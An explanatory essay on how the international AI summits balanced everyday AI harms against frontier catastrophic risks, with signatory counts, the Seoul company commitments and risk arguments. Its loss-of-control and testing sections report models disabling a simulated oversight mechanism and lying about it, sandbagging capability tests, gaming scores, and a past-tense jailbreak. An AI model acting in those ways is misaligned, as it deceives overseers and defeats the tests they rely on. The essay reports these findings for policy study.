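# Harm-centered trustworthiness and frontier catastrophic-risk safety at the international AI summits

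## The two agendas and the summits at which they met

Since November 2023 governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in 2027. The series began as a meeting about AI safety, a phrase participants have used in two senses. Some mean that the most capable models cannot cause a catastrophe or help anyone else cause one, while others mean that ordinary people can rely on AI, are treated fairly by it and can tell what is real. The summits began with the concern about catastrophe, but by February 2026 they had moved to the language of "secure and trusted AI". Observers still dispute whether that move gave the summits wider legitimacy, drew attention away from extreme risks, or did both.

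The two senses can differ widely. Suppose a rural clinic has one nurse and a chatbot. The nurse types a patient's symptoms in the patient's language, and the chatbot suggests what to do next. The company that sells the chatbot built it on a large general-purpose model that students, programmers and biologists also use through other products.

One tester goes to the clinic and asks the chatbot the questions that patients in the district really ask, in their own spelling and dialect, then has a doctor mark the answers. She compares the error rates for women and men, and finds out whether patients know that the advice comes from a machine. Another tester, without visiting the clinic, tests whether the underlying model could help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen.

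Their results can differ. A model can give poor advice in a language that is rare in its training data and still give expert answers on virology. A small model tuned for clinical use might give accurate medical advice but be useless to a terrorist. Fixing one problem also does little for the other. Blocking questions about viruses, for example, will not correct a wrong dose of malaria medicine. A newer, larger model may even get the dose right while giving the pathogen tester more cause for concern.

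### The terms and the two positions

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which governments agreed at Bletchley Park, applies the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI without changing, because more capable models have appeared.

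*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large-scale harm that is hard to reverse. Examples include a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help and the loss of human control over AI systems. The Bletchley declaration uses the word "catastrophic" and does not use "existential". Later accounts often describe the summit as being about existential risk, a narrower idea that covers human extinction and comparably permanent disasters, and which was part of the discussion around the summit.

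*Trust* is people's willingness to rely on a system, and *trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves it. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), a briefing note for civil-society groups around the New Delhi summit, treats the distinction as basic because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. For example, a nurse may follow a bad chatbot because it writes fluently, or ignore a good one after a single odd answer. A government can therefore raise trust in AI, for instance by advertising, without making any system more trustworthy. Use is also a poor guide to trust. Sengupta cites a survey in which 66% of respondents used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it.

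*Frontier safety* is the view that international AI safety work should put the catastrophic risks of frontier AI first. *Harm-centered trustworthiness* is the view that people should judge AI first by the harms it already causes those who use it or are subject to it. Proponents of this second view look mainly for reliability (the system does its task correctly and consistently for the people who use it, in their languages and conditions), fairness (it does not treat groups differently without justification) and authenticity (people can tell where content came from and whether AI made or altered it).

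Sengupta gives a fair first sketch of who holds which view. She associates the catastrophic framing with scenarios of low probability and very high impact, such as loss of control over advanced systems. She writes that many civil-society organizations, digital-rights advocates and governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) emphasize immediate harms, including algorithmic discrimination, misinformation, insecure work and loss of privacy. She calls the catastrophic scenarios "speculative", a word that many supporters of frontier safety would reject.

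The positions also differ in what testers examine. The clinic tester has to examine the whole deployed system in its setting, with its users. The setting hardly matters to the pathogen tester, because anyone might later put the same model to another use.

### Where each position came from

Harm-centered trustworthiness is the older of the two agendas in government policy. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles under five headings: inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. The leaders of the G20 endorsed them. In the same year an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which it defined as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability.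 Sengupta still uses this scheme to explain trustworthy AI in 2026. In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 member states adopted. All three texts came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their drafters worried mostly about AI that ranks job applicants, scores loans or recognizes faces.

Governments of the Global South now argue for this position most visibly, but two of its three founding texts came from wealthy countries, and the third came from UNESCO. Sengupta reports research on more than 470 AI governance documents, nearly two-thirds of which originated in Europe, the United States and China.

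Researchers had written about extreme risks from advanced AI for many years before the subject reached heads of government in 2023. That spring, an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In June, the British government announced that it would host a summit, and days before it opened, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside that of nuclear war. Britain convened the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

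On the summit's second day, Britain launched the first AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States announced its own, and other countries followed; several of these bodies have since changed their names. Governments also commissioned a scientific review of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. Frontier safety therefore entered diplomacy with staff and a research programme, whereas the older position had entered mainly as sets of principles.

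### The four summits and who endorsed their texts

The table follows the lists that governments published.

| Official name | Date | Host | Text that governments adopted | Endorsers | Notable absentees from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia, South Africa |
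| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on safety science as its annex | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, Brazil, all of Africa |
| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom, Russia |
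| AI Impact Summit | February 2026; declaration dated 19 February | India (New Delhi) | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |

Published counts differ from these, usually for minor reasons. For Bletchley, the UK government (2023) announced 28 countries and the EU on the opening day, and its list matches that count. Sengupta gives 29 countries, which is correct if New Zealand, which joined later, is included.

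Seoul's signatories are harder to count because the summit produced two lists. The full texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, show that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives the number of countries as nine. Its prose leaves out South Korea, the host, and its table names all ten countries but still gives the total as nine. The table also lists India as not having signed at Seoul. India did not sign the leaders' declaration, but its minister joined the broader statement the next day, as did ministers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The leaders' list alone makes Seoul look like a much narrower gathering than it was.

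The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list for Paris with 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73, including research institutes, advocacy groups and a company, Hugging Face. It lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Removing the duplicate leaves 57 countries, a figure that also appears in print.

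The New Delhi total grew after the summit closed. On 21 February 2026 it stood at 88, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said included 86 countries and two international organizations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91 (news agency IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries, including the EU and IFAD, a United Nations agency that finances farming in poor regions. Singh and colleagues count the two organizations twice by giving the total as 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD.

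A country's absence from a summit's list of signatories is limited evidence of its position. China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is on neither of the Seoul lists. The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit, where the American vice-president spoke, but neither signed the statement. Britain said the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

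Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 26 are also on the New Delhi list, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. Since most of the founding governments stayed, newcomers alone cannot account for the change in agenda.

### Voluntary texts and overlapping concerns

These texts are political declarations, and none is legally binding. In them governments "affirm", "recognize" and "resolve", but the texts contain no penalties and set up no body to check compliance. Nearly all the instruments that governments welcomed at New Delhi are labeled "voluntary". Singh and colleagues mistakenly write that countries "ratified" the Seoul Declaration, a term that applies to treaties. In a separate process, the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature in 2024, a framework convention on AI and human rights, which Sengupta describes as the first legally binding international instrument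 of its kind.

Companies also made promises at the summits, and these are as voluntary as the governments' promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* distinguishes the governments' Seoul texts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the pledges on risk thresholds that 16 companies signed there. Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover usage data and multilingual testing. A long list of endorsers therefore shows that many governments or firms were willing to endorse a text publicly, but it provides very little evidence of what they did afterward.

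Few of the terms used at the summits belong wholly to one side. At Bletchley, governments called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias critically important and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but a paragraph later they called work on frontier risks "especially urgent". The two sides disagree about that priority. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers recognized that models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and also that testing methods must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, so both of the clinic's testers could have quoted it to support their work. Paris had a discussion track named "Trust in AI", which, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, was meant to improve the network of safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies'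 safety commitments that Bletchley and Seoul had set up.

Many people hold parts of both positions. A health minister can want a chatbot to work in every language of the country and also want someone to have checked whether the model gives help with pathogens. The positions conflict over priorities when time, money and expertise are short, such as which tests a new institute with a small staff learns to run first, or which subject ministers spend an afternoon discussing at a two-day summit.

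## The case for putting catastrophic capabilities first

Supporters of frontier safety argue that governments should address catastrophic risks first when they meet. Their argument begins with how a catastrophe would differ from the harms that regulators already handle. They rarely say that everyday harms are unimportant. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that frontier AI is only one part of the field and that he does not mean to dismiss the rest.

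### Why a catastrophe is a different problem

A hospital can withdraw a chatbot that recommends wrong doses and compensate the patients, but no one can recall a new virus once it has begun to spread. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run the model) after publishing them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want protection against catastrophes to resemble fire-resistant building codes more than fire escapes.

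Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and the authorities change the rules for every similar aircraft. Until recently, according to Belfield, governments treated AI in much the same way. They heard about a new model when its maker chose to tell them, and they judged its risk from past harm or speculation. He calls this untenable when a model could do serious harm, or someone could steal it, before officials know what it can do. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best systems improve from month to month while major laws typically take years. Companies also have weak incentives to make up for slow regulation, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less careful rival.

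Governing frontier AI looks manageable because so few companies are involved. Belfield argues that international governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since only they can pay for the largest training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and Belfield expected another jump of that size to be possible by 2030. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the same point was central to Britain's debate in 2023, since a government could restrict its rules to a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that this would centralize power and direct effort toward speculative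 threats.

This premise is weaker than the others. Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their purpose if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centers unnecessary. The big companies also don't control some dangerous tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of specialized biological AI tools in which 23% of the best performers had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Rules for ten companies would not cover most of these tools.

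Frontier risks also cross borders. A company in one country can build a model that someone in a second country uses to harm people in a third, and a government that acts alone may drive developers elsewhere. Concern about such harm extends beyond Britain and its allies. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

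### From a capability to a disaster

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments traced frontier risk to two sources: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these risks arose partly because no one fully understood what the models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about disinformation, which frontier AI might amplify. Before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had listed "societal harms" beside misuse and loss of control, so the original agenda was never only about mass casualties. In the declaration, governments also gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, welcomed that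 clause on the day. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he read the text as international consensus that future systems could do catastrophic harm if developers did not make safety a priority.

The declaration does not explain how a capability would lead to a disaster. The International AI Safety Report gives the fullest current account. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, including China, India and Kenya. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope while the summits were widening their agenda. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition leaves to other bodies.

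How much AI adds to the risk of biological weapons depends on what stops people from making them now. An attacker needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and knowledge, and a chatbot can supply only some of these. It can explain and combine public information, and it can help troubleshoot failed experiments, which used to require years of laboratory experience. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A model like that could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack if the main obstacle is lack of expertise, but it would matter much less if the main obstacle is obtaining materials and carrying out difficult procedures. Experts disagree about which obstacle matters more, and about whether AI helps novices or trained people more.

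In a cyberattack, the attacker picks a target, finds a weakness, exploits it and then steals or destroys something. AI already helps with several of these steps. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Such an attack could be catastrophic if it hit a power grid or another system many people depend on. But defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues do not know which side will gain more. They had seen no report of a fully autonomous attack, though their evidence predates the incidents of 2026.

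Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use those abilities harmfully. And people must have deployed it with enough access and authority to do damage.

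An AI system can develop harmful tendencies even when its designers are not malicious. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. In another experiment, some models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. These were laboratory cases, and Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the end of 2025 did not yet have the combination of abilities that loss of control would require. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others find this implausible. Misuse in cyberattacks is well documented, but the evidence that AI can help with biological weapons comes from tests of related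 tasks, and the evidence for loss of control comes from experiments and theory.

### What companies agreed to do at Seoul

In May 2024 companies turned the Bletchley concerns into a procedure, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text, which is also in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, comes down to five steps:

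1. The company assesses the model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well existing safeguards work. It should also consider results from outside testers "as appropriate".
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and takes advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.
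3. It names the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. In the extreme case, if no safeguards suffice, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words that the UK government quoted.
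5. It publishes the framework. It may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should share them with governments or other trusted bodies.

The threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. A company can therefore release a model that it has found to have a dangerous capability if it believes its filters and security are good enough. Under the text, companies can also define thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or by the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

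Under the Seoul procedure, the company makes the judgement at every step, including whether to withhold a model, although outside testers and governments have a role. Ritchie and colleagues recall that, shortly before Bletchley, Rishi Sunak had said governments should not rely on developers "marking their own homework". Ministers at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds, which would have reduced the companies' discretion. The UK government's examples of severe risks included help with weapons and the ability to evade human oversight.

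By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those twelve, found many commitments too vague to tell whether the companies had kept them. The Seoul signatories also promised tools to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, which falls under harm-centered trustworthiness.

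### One threshold, from test to decision

The procedure depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Some are sets of expert questions. In others, a red team (testers who act as adversaries) tries to get past the model's safeguards, or an agent attempts a task such as breaking into a practice network. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes policies under which developers test before deployment, during training and afterward, and try to draw out everything the model can do. Without a real effort to do so, a low score is not reassuring, because the testers may have missed something the model can do.

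Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 shows how a threshold works in practice. The company's policy has a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards from level 3, where Anthropic sees a substantially increased risk of catastrophic misuse. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

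Testers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, and laws and treaties limit even research that comes close, so they use harmless or partial tasks that require similar skills. In an uplift study, one group attempts the task with only the internet, and another also has the model without its usual safeguards. The difference in performance is the uplift. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, though many were small and later models soon made them out of date. In a newer study, AI gave substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, according to Bengio and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.

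Anthropic still did not have definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model with the level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show that it had.

Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model at least doubles novices' success rate. In its study, 8 of 20 people succeed with the internet alone, and 14 of 20 succeed when they also have the model. The best estimate is a 1.75-fold increase, which is below the threshold. But because the study is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 3.2, so the results are consistent with both no help and a tripling of success. The company will release the model without new safeguards if it requires proof that the model reaches the threshold, but will add them if it must first rule that possibility out.

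OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions that year. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as having "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. All three developers released their models, so none of these cases tested the promise to withhold one.

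### What the tests can miss

The test result is the weakest part of the procedure, and every other part depends on it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now often recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on a dangerous-capability test after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also find ways to score well without doing the intended task. With better supporting software, outside groups have reportedly gotten some models to show greater hacking ability than developers had measured before release.

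Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may do well on isolated tasks but fail when it has to combine them. It is unclear whether current biological tests overstate or understate the danger. The reliability of safeguards is also in doubt, since people have got past some of them just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Supporters of frontier safety see these weaknesses as a reason to spend more on testing and to set warning levels well below the real threshold. The weaknesses also limit what anyone can conclude when a model passes a test. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues stress that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

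### The expected-loss argument

Even if a catastrophe is unlikely, supporters say, its size can justify putting it first. The usual way to make this precise is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability, which gives the expected loss. Take an invented comparison in which everyday failures of AI cause 10,000 certain deaths a year, and there is also an annual chance *p* of a disaster that would kill 50 million people. The expected losses are equal when

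*p* × 50,000,000 = 10,000, or *p* = 0.0002 = 0.02%.

That is one chance in 5,000 each year. Above it the disaster has the greater expected loss, and below it the everyday deaths do.

| Annual chance of the disaster | Expected deaths per year | Compared with 10,000 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 500 | One-twentieth |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | Half |
| 0.02% | 10,000 | Equal |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | Five times |
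| 1% | 500,000 | Fifty times |

The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If it killed all of the world's roughly eight billion people, the two sides would balance at about one chance in 800,000 a year. This troubles critics because an imagined disaster, however improbable, can outweigh any real harm if it is large enough. The argument also doesn't support prioritizing many events that the law counts as catastrophic. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which they describe as consistent with California's law on frontier AI, a catastrophe might mean dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Even an event certain to kill 50 people every year would fall far below 10,000 deaths. The case for putting catastrophes first therefore rests on the largest ones, for which there is the least evidence.

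The good a policy would do also depends on how much it reduces the expected loss, not just on the size of that loss. If *p* were 0.1% and a testing programme cut it by a tenth, the programme would save an expected 5,000 lives a year. A programme that halved the everyday deaths would save the same number. A government choosing between them has to know how far its money would reduce each risk.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate *p*. Insurers can price house fires because many houses burn each year, but no AI catastrophe of this size has happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, and researchers lack detailed models of how the threats would develop. Companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. On this view, the result of the calculation only reflects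 the assumed *p*. If one expert says 0.001% and another says 1%, the expected loss is 500 deaths a year under the first estimate and 500,000 under the second.

Supporters reply that a decision under uncertainty does not need a precise figure. In the example, it is enough to know whether *p* is above or below 0.02%. Anyone who puts the everyday deaths first on grounds of expected loss is assuming that it is below, which is itself a fairly confident claim about *p*. Waiting is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

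Thresholds partly avoid this problem, because a company can promise safeguards if a model passes a certain test, even when nobody agrees on the annual chance of a pandemic. The promise requires little of the company if the capability never appears. This is a good answer to people who would do nothing until someone can calculate the risk. It is a weaker argument for putting catastrophe *first*, because not knowing the probability doesn't show that it is high, and a government with a small budget still has to decide how much to give up for protection whose value it cannot measure.

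### Why supporters wanted a small forum

If a few companies and countries create the risk, the meeting that deals with it can be small. In *The AI Summit Series*, an essay written for the Centre for the Governance of AI before the Paris summit, Velasco argues that presidents and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several AI meetings to attend, and will not come to another unless it offers something different. No other major forum concentrated on the most advanced AI. Velasco adds that with five broad workstreams, as at Paris, leaders would either deal with each superficially or neglect some.

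Velasco also thinks a stable agenda helps hosts, especially poorer ones, build on the previous host's work. She wants companies at the summits because she thinks a states-only forum such as the G7 could not have produced the Seoul commitments.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to its clearly defined scope. They warn that a broader AI summit would bring in many more technology companies and could get caught up in disputes over social media. They propose two tracks, one of which would bring together a core group of countries with significant capabilities and the leading companies for talks on advanced AI. They admit that a summit about safety alone might seem too negative and push the technology's benefits aside. The Montreal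 comparison supports a narrow agenda better than it supports a small group of participants, since every member state of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

The Bletchley summit was small, but it included countries other than the UK's allies and the leading AI powers. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also took part. The core group that Velasco and colleagues propose would be more selective. Possible criteria for membership include national AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over the companies that build the most advanced systems. Countries that do not meet the criteria would have a place only in the broader second track, although a catastrophe could affect their people too.

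The writers who make this case are also a fairly small group. Belfield, Bengio and Anderljung all co-wrote the 30-author memo by Velasco and colleagues, as did two researchers from Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a seat. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a reader might infer from the number of names, although the memo notes that not every author endorses every recommendation.

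By 2026 some supporters were asking for less exclusive arrangements. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, sent the New Delhi organizers its *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026). It asked for a closed-door briefing for senior officials on how attackers had exploited advanced AI, more frequent summits, and national commitments on extreme risks such as loss of control and AI help with weapons. It also asked governments to support safety tests in more languages and to give countries of the Global South the means to evaluate advanced models themselves.

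## The case for putting everyday harms first

Most people who want governments to start with everyday harms would agree that an AI-assisted pandemic would be worse than a biased loan decision. They disagree with supporters of frontier safety about what to do first, for three reasons. Civil-society groups and critical scholars argue on rights grounds that AI already hurts people who have little power to stop it. Officials in India and other developing countries argue on development grounds that people cannot benefit from systems that fail them. Some researchers want policy to rest on evidence of harms that have already been observed.

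Speakers often treat these arguments as one, but they can lead to different policies. A rights group may oppose a national face-recognition system because it works well, while a minister interested mainly in development may welcome it for the same reason. A strict empiricist would set aside any undocumented harm, however ordinary.

### Harm to people with little power to object

The 2023 open letter that called for a pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR, rejected the letter. It called the harms of AI "real and present", traced them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and argued that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Reuters' *AI experts disown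 Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, on the moral point: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems already do serious harm to identifiable people.
2. Much of this harm falls on people who did not choose the system and have little power to refuse it or obtain redress.
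3. Governments should stop wrongs against such people before they spend scarce effort on harms that may never happen.
4. So governments should put present harms first.

The first two premises have good support. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, cite the best-known measurement, a 2018 study of commercial software that classified faces by gender. The software was wrong for 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. Those rates describe the products of that time, but the concern remains. According to *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), Black Americans have borne disproportionate harm from systems that range from biased facial recognition to discriminatory hiring tools. The people harmed usually cannot switch to different software, because the customer is a police force or an employer.

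Most of the dispute is about the third premise. If powerlessness gives people a claim to priority, the victims of a catastrophe would have that claim too, because they would also have no say. Poor people would probably have the least protection in an engineered pandemic, and children not yet born have no way to object.

Rights advocates can reply that a rights violation cannot be offset like a loss in the expected-loss calculation. If the police jail a man after a false face match, he has a claim against them that a slightly lower chance of a pandemic does not cancel. A court can also order a known company to stop a known practice. This is a strong reason not to sacrifice present victims to reduce future risks, but it does not settle what an international summit should discuss, since a national court may be the best place to help the man. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential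 Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that climate summits give global warming priority over air pollution and habitat loss, and considers it natural for an international AI meeting to likewise concentrate on global dangers.

But many present harms cross borders too. In Uganda, activists have raised concerns about face-recognition cameras that the Chinese company Huawei supplied to the police, who credit them with more than 836 arrests. Not everyone in this camp would put present harms first. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a 2023 statement on AI harms signed by Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser. Nelson cited a working group whose members agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

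### Systems that fail the people they are meant for

According to the development argument, a country that wants nurses, teachers and farmers to use AI in their work has to make its systems reliable before it can expect much benefit. Those workers will give up on a system that keeps failing in their language or conditions. If they keep using it, its mistakes will cancel part of the benefit.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), written for the New Delhi summit, calls the ability to adopt AI safely a "critical prerequisite" for social and economic gains. Governments have reasoned similarly. Kenya's digital masterplan, as Segun and colleagues describe it, requires assurance that AI systems operate safely and in a well-understood way before broad deployment. India set up a working group on "Safe and Trusted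 AI" for the summit, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. According to Sengupta, the group started from bias, misinformation and mistaken automated decisions, and their effects on public trust.

Some failures have nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Power cuts can take a diagnostic tool offline while a nurse is using it. A credit-scoring system that ignores the informal economy may refuse a market trader who has a steady income but no bank records. The United Nations Development Programme's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme*, launched in early 2025, treats the safeguards that frontier developers build into their models as necessary but insufficient, because they cannot cover all the ways harm appears locally.

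UNDP collected submissions from practitioners in 60 countries and sorted them by theme. Misinformation made up 26%, gaps in governance 23%, the effects of "low-resource" languages (those with little digital text) 14%, child safety 9%, and financial fraud 7%. Bias and discrimination, which are central to the rights argument, made up only 6%. None of the ten themes was about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. But UNDP sought out people already working on online trust and safety, so its figures are a better guide to their work than to what whole populations fear.

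A critic could accept all this and still conclude that poor countries need more AI sooner, with less testing. If the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, a mediocre chatbot may be better than nothing. That is sometimes true, and a ministry should compare the chatbot with the care patients get now, since comparing it with a perfect doctor would rule out almost everything. The development side replies that access to a system does little good if it does not work for the people who have it. Mago and Tewari, who summarized discussions held on four continents before the summit, write that without serious investment in neglected languages AI will be "at best irrelevant and inaccessible" to much of society.

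### Whether distrust holds people back

Supporters of the development argument often add that people distrust AI, so governments should make it trustworthy, and then people will use it. The survey that Sengupta cites does not fit this well, because 66% of respondents used AI regularly while 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% (66 − 46) therefore used AI regularly despite not being willing to trust it. The share could be as high as 54% if everyone who was unwilling to trust AI also used it regularly.

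It may still affect what they use AI for. According to an OpenAI report that Sengupta also cites, 73% of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, including practical guidance and looking things up. The harm from a wrong answer can range from a ruined dinner, when someone asks for a recipe, to a patient's death, when a nurse asks about a dose. A single figure for willingness to trust "AI" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

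Raising trust without improving the system can make results worse. Researchers wrote in 2004 that trust strongly influences whether people rely on automation too much or too little. Suppose a nurse working alone makes the right decision in 85 of 100 cases. Not knowing when a chatbot is right, she follows its advice in some cases and uses her own judgement in the rest. The invented figures below show how many of her 100 decisions would be right on average.

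| Quality of the chatbot | She follows it in 30% of cases | She follows it in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right in 75 of 100 cases | 82 | 77 |
| Right in 95 of 100 cases | 88 | 93 |

If an advertising campaign persuades a clinician to follow a poor chatbot more often, she makes five fewer right decisions in every hundred, because her distrust of it had been protecting her patients. The same campaign for a good chatbot leads her to make five more right decisions in every hundred.

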